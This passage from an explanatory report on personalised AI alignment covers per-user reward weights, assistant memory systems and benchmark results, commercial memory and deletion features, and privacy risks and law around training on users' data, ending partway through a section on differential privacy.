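Training ten million adapters and loading the right one for each request are bigger obstacles than storing them, since even 84 TB would fit on a handful of large hard drives. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider reinforcement learning for each user infeasible at scale, because it can be unstable and needs orders of magnitude more compute than steering a shared model as it generates text.

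### Turning user weights into text

User weights take up the least space, but they only score replies. The simplest way to use them is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes, say, 16 emails and the system shows Tom the one with the highest personal reward. Rezk and colleagues consider the delay from generating the extra drafts too long for personalised writing.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, reduce the computing needed to score candidates. They found that scoring a set of candidates with a reward model of 8 billion parameters takes about as much computing as writing them. Their replacement has between 1 and 30 million parameters and reuses numbers the language model computed while writing, so it doesn't process the text again. It takes the user's history from the prompt and has no separate weights for each user. Scoring then takes almost no computing,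 but the language model still has to write all the candidates.

Reward-guided decoding avoids writing several replies. At each step, the system takes the language model's most likely next words and picks the one with the highest

score(v) = log π(v | x, y_<t) + λ · r_u(v | x, y_<t)

Here v is a possible next word, y_<t is the text so far, and r_u is the user's reward model. The first term favours words that are likely under the language model, which keeps the text fluent, and λ sets how strongly the user's preferences count. For example, suppose the language model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.5 as the first word of Tom's email and "Dear" a probability of 0.3. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.69 and −1.20. If Tom's reward is 0 for "Sorry" and 1 for "Dear", then with λ = 0.5, "Dear" scores −0.70, slightly below "Sorry" at −0.69. With λ = 1, "Dear" scores −0.20 and ranks above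 "Sorry".

The score is the logarithm of π × e^(λr). Reward-guided decoding therefore approximates the formula for the best model under RLHF one word at a time, with λ in place of 1/τ. The approximation is imperfect because the reward model has to score unfinished text. A model trained to compare whole emails may have little basis for scoring "Dear" above "Sorry". Rezk and colleagues found that examples in the prompt worked better than reward-guided decoding on larger models, and they couldn't use PAL to guide decoding at all.

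Ma and colleagues also tried steering only where the language model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 0.69 when two words are equally likely and 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 99%. They leave the model's choice unchanged when entropy is below a threshold, and above it they steer more strongly towards the user's taste as entropy rises. This achieved part of the benefit of best-of-n selection while generating only one reply.

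These methods can also work together. Gârbacea expects the best systems to use the prompt for a user's immediate circumstances and trained weights for stable, long-term preferences.

### One preference, from first sign to revision

Commercial assistants rely heavily on stored text, called memory. Rijo describes the usual process as a loop of capture, storage, retrieval and maintenance. Each step affects how the assistant handles Tom's preferences for emails to his brother.

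In May, the assistant drafts a short email to the brother, and Tom adds two warm paragraphs before sending it. A system that remembers things only when explicitly asked will not learn from this edit. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, acknowledges that ChatGPT's first memory feature had this weakness because it relied on strong cues such as the word "remember".

If the system does notice the edit, a language model turns it into a note. "Tom likes long, warm emails" is easy to use, but a single edit is too little evidence for it. "In May, Tom made an email to his brother longer and warmer" requires the system to do more interpretation later, but it records the setting and the date, which the system will need if Tom does something different.

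In August, Tom asks for an email telling his brother that he can't come to lunch on Sunday. The simplest systems put every stored note in the prompt, which *PersistBench* (2026) describes as common in deployed assistants. Others search for relevant notes by converting each to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In Rijo's example, a search for "budget pacing" finds a note about "daily spend limits". A search on Tom's request should find the May note, because both concern emails to his brother. It might not find "Tom wants to approve emails before they go out", which has nothing to do with lunch. Some systems therefore also rank notes by recency and importance.

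After finding a note about a user's preference, the system must still decide whether to use it. A message cancelling lunch, for example, may not need to be long and warm, even if the user likes such messages. *PairPref* (2026) tests this judgement by keeping the request and the preference fixed and changing the situation, so that the preference should shape the reply in one case but not the other. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses people's choices to train a reward model for this judgement. The model takes the user's stored memory as input and scores whether, and how, a reply should draw on it.

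The assistant writes a long email about lunch, and Tom cuts it to two lines. He may prefer shorter emails now that he and his brother are on better terms, or he may have cut this one because lunch was a small matter or he was in a hurry. If the system replaces the May note with "Tom likes short emails", it may make his next difficult message to his brother sound cold. If it keeps both notes, they conflict. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI admitting that ChatGPT's saved memories could contradict one another. A better revision would be "long and warm for serious matters, short for arrangements", but two emails provide little evidence for it.

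### Mistakes that persist

A misunderstanding usually ends with the conversation, but one saved to memory can affect replies for months. If a user snaps "just give me the answer" late one night, the system may record a passing mood as a trait. People also often choose differently when asked again a few days later, so a system that saved a permanent note after every choice would record many preferences that don't last.

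Other notes are accurate when the system writes them but become false later. In an example from OpenAI, someone who once asked ChatGPT for a dinner recommendation in Singapore later asks for takeaway food from home in California, and the assistant suggests places in Singapore. The system can use a trip's end date to decide when to revise the note, but a note such as "Tom and his brother have only just started speaking again" has no such date.

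An assistant can also use a true and current preference in the wrong setting, which *PersistBench* calls cross-domain leakage. Ana keeps explanations short with her family, but an assistant that stores only "Ana dislikes explanations" might send a customer a blunt refusal.

The hardest mistake to correct is a wrong inference that the user never sees. A system might conclude from Tom's long emails that he is lonely and start suggesting social clubs. Tom would notice the odd suggestions but wouldn't know which stored note to delete. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, argues that a stored profile records what the system inferred the user meant more than what the user said. Anyone checking such a profile therefore has to look for false conclusions as well as misquoted facts.

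### Telling a change from a slip

A system that learns from Tom for months has to decide how quickly to believe that he has changed. One approach is to give recent evidence more weight, for instance by multiplying each choice by

2^(−age/h)

where h is the half-life, the time it takes for a choice to lose half its influence. Suppose Tom chose the longer email ten times in spring, then chose the shorter one three times four months later. With a half-life of 30 days, each old choice counts for 1/16, so the spring choices total 0.6 against 3 for the recent ones, and the system switches to short emails. With a half-life of a year, the spring choices still total 8, and the system keeps writing long ones.

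A short half-life also discards useful evidence. If Tom makes one choice a week, a half-life of 30 days means that the combined weight of his past choices never exceeds that of about seven new ones, however long he uses the assistant. A half-life of a year raises the limit to about 76. With the shorter half-life, the system adapts sooner to a real change, but a few careless answers also distort its estimates more. The best half-life probably differs by preference, since a taste for plain language may last for decades and an interest in Singapore hotels for a month.

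Another approach is to store temporary wishes separately. Gârbacea distinguishes adaptation to the immediate context, to patterns within a session and to a person's long-term characteristics, and describes the main difficulty as telling a stable signal from passing noise. With user weights, a system can add a session offset s:

r_u(x, y) = (w_u + s) · φ(x, y)

Mia's lasting weights w_u on brevity and formality were (1.25, −0.75). While she writes to a court one afternoon, her corrections might produce an offset s of (−0.5, 2). The total is then (0.75, 1.25), so the assistant writes formally. When the session ends, s returns to zero and w_u is unchanged. If similar offsets appear in many sessions, the system can move part of them into w_u. If they appear only when she writes legal letters, it should store them as a separate preference for that task.

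The system can also ask the user again. PReF's rule for choosing questions could support this if old answers lost weight in its evidence matrix H. After Mia's 16 comparisons on brevity, the brevity entry in H was about 4, and the uncertainty about a new pair differing by one unit of brevity was 0.5. If those answers lose half their weight, the entry falls to about 2.5 and the uncertainty rises to 0.63. Eventually a question about brevity becomes worth asking again. But questions interrupt the user, so the system should save them for cases where a wrong guess would matter.

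New evidence should not erase what the system learned about other tastes. If Mia makes a few new choices, mostly about formality, the system can fit them while penalising movement away from her old weights:

½ (w − w_old)ᵀ H (w − w_old)

With entries of 4 for brevity and 1 for formality, moving the brevity weight by one unit adds a penalty of 2, while moving the formality weight by one unit adds 0.5. The well-established preference is therefore harder to change than the uncertain one.

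Adapters are harder to update safely. Training one on Tom's last five emails changes weights that also affect how the model handles his recipes and travel plans. The developer can mix older examples into the training, but that means keeping more of his private text. The developer can also save earlier versions of the adapter in order to undo a bad update. Updating the adapter doesn't change the shared model, whose weights stay frozen.

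None of these methods can tell why a preference changed, and months of reading an assistant's drafts may have altered Tom's taste.

### What benchmarks of long-term memory found in 2026

Early memory benchmarks mostly tested whether a model could find a fact in a long history. *PERMA* (2026) makes this criticism of LongMemEval, whose histories run from 115,000 to more than 1.5 million tokens (words or parts of words). In PERMA's own benchmark, preferences build up through events, and the conversations include realistic noise, such as a user asking about "that game" without naming it. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) describes the relevant evidence in PersonaMem, another benchmark, as sparse and mixed with unrelated topics. Changes are rare in the older benchmarks. According to *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), updates are spread over at most two sessions in LongMemEval and three in PersonaMem.

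*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) introduces MemPABench, which tests whether assistants learn how a person wants to be helped. It covers 14 interaction preferences, such as how much the assistant explains, whether it asks before acting and whether it contacts the user unprompted. Each preference can differ between work and personal life, so the assistant has 28 settings to learn for each user. Gemini-3.8-Flash plays the four users, who are characters from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, renamed so that assistants can't rely on prior knowledge of the characters.

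Each user has 99 sessions spread over four months of story time. In 94 of them, the assistant carries out tasks and the user reacts to its behaviour without naming the preferred setting. In the other five, something goes wrong and the user changes one preference. For instance, a user might start requiring approval after the assistant sends a message too early. The assistant then takes short tests in which it must choose a setting and act on it, with access to its memory but not to the old conversations.

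Li and colleagues tested four memory systems. In file memory, a language model condenses old conversations into one document, which the assistant reads in full. Simple RAG stores the raw messages and retrieves the ones most similar to the user's latest message. Mem0 and MemOS are ready-made memory systems that also search for relevant entries. The table averages each system's results over GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last two columns cover only preferences that differ between settings or that changed.

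| Memory | Correct setting | Correct both at work and in personal life | Correct both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| File memory | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Simple RAG | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Given the correct setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Choosing at random would give the correct setting 45.2% of the time, so three of the four systems learned almost nothing usable from four months of sessions. File memory beat no memory by 9.6 points, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 15.6. Results varied less between models than between users. With file memory, the models averaged between 57% and 63%, while the gain over no memory ranged from about 4 points for one user to 20 for another.

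Searching by similarity seems to be the main reason for the failures. When Li and colleagues inspected samples of what the assistants had read before choosing, an applicable preference appeared in 54% of cases with file memory and in 2% with the other three systems. One user had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent unprompted. All four systems had stored the objection, but only file memory showed it to the assistant when a similar decision arose. Simple RAG retrieved the old reminder but not the objection. Mem0, MemOS and similar retrieval did well on PERMA, which tests preferences about content, such as the kind of game someone likes. A request about games resembles a note about games, but a request to book a meeting doesn't resemble "don't remind me". A system might avoid much of this problem by always loading its notes on how to behave and searching only for the rest.

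File memory did best overall but worst at keeping a user's work and personal preferences apart, because it could record a preference about one as a general rule. For example, one user wanted to handle personal tasks one at a time but wanted topics grouped together at work. File memory recorded the first preference as a general rule, and three of the four models then followed it at work. In 26.9% of the cases where a user's work and personal preferences differed, the assistant applied one of the two preferences in both settings.

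Choosing the correct setting did not guarantee that the assistant followed it. HY4-Preview correctly chose to hide its reasoning, but then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. For the five hardest settings, which also included brief replies and asking for information step by step, telling the assistant the correct setting raised correct choices from 33% to 96%. The share of replies that followed the setting well rose only from 24% to 59%. Better memory would not fix these failures, because they come from the model's own tendencies.

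The benchmark has only four simulated users, 18 preferences that differ between work and personal life, and 20 that change. Each stable preference came up in just three sessions. The results are therefore better evidence of where memory systems fail than of how often they would fail for real users.

OpenAI's scores for ChatGPT are higher and cover different skills. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, recall of facts rose from 67.9% in the 2025 version to 82.8% in the 2026 version, following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and staying accurate as time passes from 52.2% to 75.1%. The Decoder gives an earlier score of 31.4% for following preferences, probably for the 2024 version. OpenAI's examples are mostly preferences about content, such as offering vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, and results from MemPABench and PERMA also suggest that memory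 works better for this kind of preference.

### What assistants stored in late 2026

By late 2026, the main assistants no longer needed users to ask them to remember things. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources ChatGPT may draw on, depending on the user's plan and region: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. A background process that OpenAI calls dreaming combines information from many chats and updates it over time, changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

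Claude saved individual topics during a chat, including the user's work, the people in their life and their preferred style of communication. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that each project has a separate memory, which should reduce leakage between contexts. Claude stored sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics only if the user turned on an option to allow it, and it never stored government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status. ChatGPT did not exclude these sensitive subjects by default, and OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it.

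According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, Gemini stored facts and instructions that users entered, such as "Remember that I don't own a car", and could refer to past chats. A feature called Personal Intelligence, which Google first offered to paying subscribers in the United States, also let Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and search history if the user connected them.

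Meta AI remembered details from chats, and Meta shared them across a user's linked accounts. Meta also personalised replies using the user's age, gender and interests, some of which it inferred from activity on its other products. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that can send emails and make purchases. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that Muse will remember details a person mentioned only once.

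Assistants differ in how they let users see and edit what they remember. Claude listed everything it remembered under topics that users could open, edit or delete. ChatGPT showed a summary that users could correct, but OpenAI says the summary may omit details. ChatGPT could also list the sources behind a personalised reply, though not necessarily every factor that shaped it. Gemini usually labelled replies that used saved information, but Google warns that the label sometimes appears by mistake. Muse kept a full record of what it had done and planned to do, which helps users check its actions but may not show the inferences behind them.

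Deleting information once did not always remove it, because it was often stored in several places. In ChatGPT, users had to delete both the chat and any separate saved memory. An option called "Don't mention this again" only made ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. OpenAI could also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. In Claude, memories remained after the chats they came from were deleted, although in the older version deleting a chat also removed it from memory. To remove something that Gemini had learned from a connected app, users had to disconnect the app and delete every chat that contained the information. Meta warned that Meta AI might still mention a deleted detail if the user had discussed it recently.

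**Exporting.** Anthropic included memories in its data exports and offered an experimental way to move them to and from other assistants. Meta let users export a copy of their Meta AI information, although the download link could take up to 30 days to arrive. Gemini could import memories from rival assistants. Google's *Make the switch* describes the process. Users paste a ready-made prompt into their old assistant, then paste the summary it writes of their preferences into Gemini. This spares them from having to teach Gemini those preferences again, but it also carries over the old assistant's mistakes, without the conversations that might expose them.

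**Turning memory off.** Memory was on by default for Claude's individual plans and, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, for Gemini users in the UK. Claude users could either pause memory without deleting it or permanently reset it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also offered temporary or incognito chats that added nothing to memory.

Users had to choose separately whether to keep a chat out of memory and whether to keep it out of training. OpenAI could use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models unless users opted out, and Muse users could also opt out of training. Meta promised not to share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, but chats with Meta AI could influence ads in some regions. Meta also planned a version of Muse for later in 2026 that would encrypt each user's data and conversations with a key only that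 user held, so Meta could not read them.

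## Why is private data hard to use for training?

Much of the information that would help with private tasks was never recorded. A therapist may write only half a page of notes after an hour's conversation. Few families write down why they stopped lending money to one of the children. Tom's email archive contains the emails he sent but not the drafts he abandoned, so it lacks the rejected examples that training on comparisons needs alongside the chosen ones. Recording more would help only partly, because people may speak more carefully when they know they are being recorded.

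### Information shared for one purpose

Where records do exist, people usually made them for another purpose. Tom, for example, told an assistant about last year's reconciliation to get an email written. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains why training on his request could violate his privacy even though he typed it into a company's website himself. In her theory, sharing information respects privacy when it follows the setting's norms about who may pass what to whom, so information isn't simply private or public.

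Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information, and the terms for sharing it, such as in confidence or by legal duty. A doctor who sends a diagnosis to a specialist follows the norms of medicine, but sending it to the patient's employer breaks them, even though only the recipient has changed. When a company trains a shared model on Tom's request, the recipients may include anyone who uses the model, and the terms change from writing one email to improving a product. The request also contains information about his brother, who agreed to neither use.

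The theory is harder to apply to chatbots because their norms are unsettled. Some people treat a chatbot as a confidant and others as a search box. Critics also object that judging new practices by old norms favours the status quo. Nissenbaum replies that a new flow of information can be justified if it serves the purposes of its setting better than the old one did. By that test, training on therapy transcripts would have to make therapy better, not just improve a model, and do so without making patients less willing to talk.

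### Who agrees to share

A developer can ask for permission, but the people who give it differ from those who don't. The Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network required patients' consent, and Tu and colleagues reported in 2004 that 6.9% of enrolled patients died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those not enrolled. Many of the sickest patients died or left before a nurse could ask them. A model trained only on the enrolled patients would have greatly underestimated how deadly strokes are. In 2009, Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of consent to use medical records and found that people who consented differed from those who didn't in age, sex, income and health, but the direction varied from study to study, so there is no standard correction for the bias.

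Asking for consent can skew data on users' tastes, because people with different tastes may consent at different rates. Suppose half of users want plain replies about family trouble and half want warm ones, and that 40% of the first group and 10% of the second allow training. Then 80% of the data comes from people who want plain replies, and collecting ten times as much data wouldn't change that share. Developers who knew both consent rates could correct for this by counting each person in the second group four times. But they rarely know the tastes of people who declined, so they usually can't calculate those rates. Adjusting for age or country helps only to the extent that these predict taste.

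Fitting each user's weights separately avoids only part of the problem, because the reward features are still learned from people who agreed to share their data. If the people who care most about discretion all decline, the model may have no feature for discretion.

### Tastes can identify a person

Consent still matters when names are removed, because people can sometimes be identified from the remaining data. In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 subscribers, without their names, and offered a million dollars for a better recommender. Narayanan and Shmatikov showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008) that eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the subscribers' records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. They also compared the data with public reviews by about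 50 users of the film site IMDb and found two almost certain matches. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from US regulators.

Ratings of obscure films made subscribers much easier to identify. If one subscriber in 1,000 has rated each of three films, and tastes are independent, only one in a billion has rated all three. Real tastes overlap, so the true share is higher, but the dataset contained fewer than half a million people, so three such ratings could still single someone out.

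Choices between AI replies identify a person less reliably, because people contradict themselves. Suppose someone has 100 of Mia's choices and wants to find her among 1,500 pseudonymous raters who judged the same pairs. If people repeat their own choices 68% of the time and match a stranger's 50% of the time, each match multiplies the odds that a record is hers by 0.68/0.5, or 1.36, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.32/0.5, or 0.64. With 68 matches and 32 mismatches, the odds rise about 750-fold, but the chance that the record is hers is still only one in three. With 19 choices, the median in PRISM, the odds rise about fourfold. Prompt text is usually a greater risk, since a few details about a loan and a brother could identify Tom to anyone who knows the family.

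A choice can also be sensitive when the rater's identity is already known. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompt and both replies are often public or machine-written, so the preference is the private part. On a political question, it may reveal a person's beliefs or group membership. Rankings are a more efficient way to collect preferences than single comparisons, but *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that they reveal more about each rater. One comparison has two possible outcomes, while a ranking of nine replies, the most that InstructGPT's raters handled at once, has 362,880.

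### What a trained model can reveal

A language model can reveal private data it was trained on. It learns to predict its training text, and sometimes it learns a passage well enough to repeat it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues examined 1,800 GPT-2 outputs that they suspected were memorized and found that 604 copied training text word for word. Some contained names, phone numbers or addresses. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT for about $200.

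A model is much more likely to copy text that is repeated in its training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated passages that appeared ten times in the data about 1,000 times as often as passages that appeared once. Tom's email would probably appear only once, so the risk is lower, but some of the passages that GPT-2 copied came from a single document.

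A model can also reveal whether a particular record was in its training data, because it tends to fit text it has seen slightly better than similar text it hasn't. If a model was trained on one clinic's patients, the fact that someone is in the data is itself medical information. The risk is modest for large general models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that even strong tests for whether a record was in the training data scored below 0.7 in realistic conditions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The risk is usually higher when a developer trains repeatedly on a small dataset, such as when fitting an adapter to one person.

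How much a model reveals about its preference data depends partly on the training method. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), Pappu, Porter and colleagues found that models were less likely to memorise data used for the reward model and reinforcement learning than data used for direct fine-tuning. Models trained with a close relative of DPO also copied more than models trained with RLHF. One likely reason is that only methods like DPO train the language model directly on the compared texts. Feng, Kasa and colleagues also found in 2024 that it was easier to detect whether a text had been in the training data when a model was trained with DPO than with RLHF's usual algorithm.

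Averaging many people's answers doesn't fully prevent leakage either. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) trained language models on regional averages from the World Values Survey, which asks about religion, politics and gender roles. Someone with access to a model's weights could often tell which region a set of answers came from. This exposed the views of groups without identifying any respondent, but a group can be small. A personalised system can expose people more directly, because its user weights describe a person's tastes and anyone who can read them doesn't need an attack.

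Finally, a model can infer private traits from remarks that seem harmless, whether or not it trained on anything by that person. Staab, Vero and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) by asking models to guess traits such as location, income and sex from 520 public Reddit profiles. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. One commenter gave a clue to their location by complaining about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. Human annotators had supplied the correct answers, labelling only traits they could work out themselves, so the result doesn't show that a model can infer 85% of anyone's traits. Still, deleting names and places from Tom's emails may leave enough clues for a model to infer them.

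### What European law allows

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has a rule similar to contextual integrity. A company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them, a principle called purpose limitation. *CHAPTER II*, the copy of these principles published by Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, lists what a company must consider before reusing data without fresh consent. These factors include the link between the old and new purposes, the company's relationship with the people concerned, the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for those people. The company must also tell them about the new purpose before reusing their data.

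The GDPR has stricter rules for special categories of data. It prohibits processing data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, or that concerns health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has manifestly made public. The list doesn't include a family's finances, but it might cover a user's wish for a faith-based reply about a bereavement, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the prohibition extends to data that reveals such traits only indirectly. Applied strictly, that ruling could bring many ordinary preference records under the special rules.

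Outside the special categories, a company can rely on consent or on a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests don't override. People can withdraw consent, though this doesn't make earlier training unlawful. They can also object to processing based on legitimate interest and, in many cases, demand erasure. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as for legal claims and for research that erasure would seriously impair.

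The EU is considering changing these rules through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German trade report, the text would confirm that companies can develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, with safeguards and a right to object. Training sets could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

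Supporters and critics disagree about how much protection would remain. According to KIberblick, the text would keep the test that weighs a company's interest against the individual's. Max Schrems argues in *AI*, a statement by the privacy campaign group noyb, that the company's interest would typically win and that the promised safeguards add nothing to existing law. The text would also treat pseudonymised data as non-personal when held by a third party that cannot identify the people in it. This matters for personalisation research, which needs rater IDs. The Netflix case shows how hard it is to be sure that nobody can identify the people in such data.

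None of this was law by early December 2026. The European Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations could begin. A separate part of the package, which amends the EU's AI Act, took effect in July 2026. The think tank CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) analysed a version of this part that lets companies use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in any AI system. That could help measure consent bias, but it does not give companies general permission to train on health records.

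### Health privacy in the United States

The HIPAA Privacy Rule, the main US health-privacy regulation, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle their records. They can use records for treatment, payment and their own operations without asking the patient. But they usually need the patient's written authorisation to give records to an AI company for training a general product, unless they first remove identifying details or a review board waives the requirement for research.

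If a therapist's private notes on what a patient said in a session are kept apart from the rest of the medical record, nearly every use by anyone else requires authorisation. For other records, a hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and detailed addresses, or have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. Removing identifiers works better for tables than for conversations, because a transcript without names can still describe events so specific that only one family would recognise them.

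HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the information. It covers what Ana's therapist writes about her panic attacks, but generally not what she tells a consumer chatbot about them. Other laws cover some of what HIPAA leaves out. Washington State, for example, requires companies to get consent before collecting more consumer health data than a requested service needs. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) notes that California treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information. An assistant's conclusion that Ana is anxious can therefore be regulated like her own words.

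### Deleting a record and removing its effect

Stored notes about a user sit in searchable storage, where a company can find and delete them. A model's weights have no entry for Tom. Training changes the weights a little at a time, and after T steps they are

w_T = w_0 − η × [g_1(w_0) + g_2(w_1) + … + g_T(w_(T−1))]

where η is the step size and g_k is the gradient from the data used in step k. Each gradient depends on the weights left by all earlier steps. If Tom's email contributed to step 1,000, subtracting that step's gradient would not undo its effect on every step that followed. The sure method is to train again without the email, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model and requires the company to keep everyone else's data.

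Small personal models are much easier to correct. Mia's three comparisons gave her weights of (1.25, −0.75) for brevity and formality. If she withdraws the third, the system can recalculate her weights from the other two with almost no compute, giving (1, −0.25). But if Mia had also been one of the raters whose ratings helped produce the shared features, her influence on those features would remain.

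Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that take less compute than retraining and adjust a finished model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. The information can remain in the model even after its behaviour changes. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each, a routine way to save memory, raised this to 83%.

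Whether the right to erasure applies to a model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's data protection regulators, says this must be decided case by case. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and a model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of obtaining anyone's training data from it by means reasonably likely to be used. A model tuned on recordings to mimic one person's voice can never count as anonymous. An adapter trained to write like Tom seems similar, although the EDPB does not discuss that case.

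If regulators find that a company trained on data unlawfully, they can order it to erase part of the dataset. If that is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as the measure is proportionate. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos.

### Which developers train on users' chats

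Most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026). *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as collecting conversations to improve their responses.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets users of its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company can train its models on their data, and they can change their choice at any time. If they agree, Anthropic keeps the data for five years and uses it to improve its models' skills, such as coding and reasoning, and its systems for detecting harmful content. The policy also covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on those plans. It doesn't cover Claude's business, government and education services, or software that uses Claude through Anthropic's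 programming interface (API), Amazon or Google.

OpenAI similarly treats personal and business data differently. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a critical blog post that draws on OpenAI's documentation, explains that users of personal accounts can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" or filing a request through OpenAI's privacy portal. OpenAI excludes business and API data by default. Opting out doesn't affect data that OpenAI has already used. The post also reports complaints that the setting had switched itself back on, but these are anecdotes from a web forum, and OpenAI says it respects opt-outs.

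When training is on by default, users can object, but that is weaker than consent. The GDPR requires consent to be a clear affirmative act, so companies that train by default in Europe generally rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis instead. Defaults also skew the data. Businesses are mostly excluded, so law firms' drafts and clinics' letters are likely to be scarce, while personal chats come disproportionately from people who never changed the setting. A user's setting also covers other people's words in the chat. Tom can opt out of training on his own chats, but if his brother asks an assistant how to answer Tom's email, the brother's setting determines whether Tom's words can be used for training.

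## How can a system learn from private data without exposing it?

A developer can collect users' choices and add enough random noise that nobody can tell from the result what any one user contributed. It can also leave the choices on each user's phone and do the learning there. Personalisation usually needs both methods, because the noise that protects a user's data also obscures the preferences the system is trying to learn.

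### What epsilon measures

Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith defined in 2006, compares a program's output with what it would have been if one entry in the data had been different. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except for one entry. A randomised program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

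The output might be an average, a table or a trained model. When ε (epsilon) is small, the two datasets produce almost the same distribution of outputs, so the output reveals little about the entry that differs between them.

Epsilon can be understood as a limit on what an observer can learn. Suppose that δ is 0 and Tom's brother thinks there is an even chance that Tom chose the warm email. Jiang and colleagues show that, however he analyzes the output, his odds can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. He can become at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, 73% if it is 1, and 95% if it is 3. At 8, the limit is 99.97%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection, although a real attacker may learn much less than it allows.

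The δ term allows a small probability that the limit on the odds fails. This probability should be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records, because a program that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it exposed somebody every time.

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about people in general. If a study finds that most people want a warm tone when emailing an estranged brother, anyone can guess that Tom does too, whether or not he took part.

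### A choice, a record or a whole person

The definition doesn't specify what counts as one entry. Label protection covers only which reply Tom chose and treats his request and both replies as public. Record protection covers the whole comparison, and person-level protection covers everything he contributed. Label protection would do little to protect Tom, because his request mentions the loans and the reconciliation.

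Privacy losses add up across entries. Chen and colleagues calculate that someone who supplies ten rankings at ε = 1 each can face a total ε of 10. At that level, an observer's odds could rise about 22,000-fold. The problem is worse for HH, a dataset many private methods use, because its 115 raters made an average of about 1,400 training comparisons each. At ε = 1 per comparison, simple addition gives the average rater a total of 1,400. More careful accounting would lower that total, but not enough to provide meaningful privacy.

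In 2017, Tang and colleagues examined Apple's early use of differential privacy in the Mac operating system. They found that each item sent to Apple had an ε of 1 or 2, but the total could reach 16 a day, and the limit reset every day. Apple disputed parts of the analysis.

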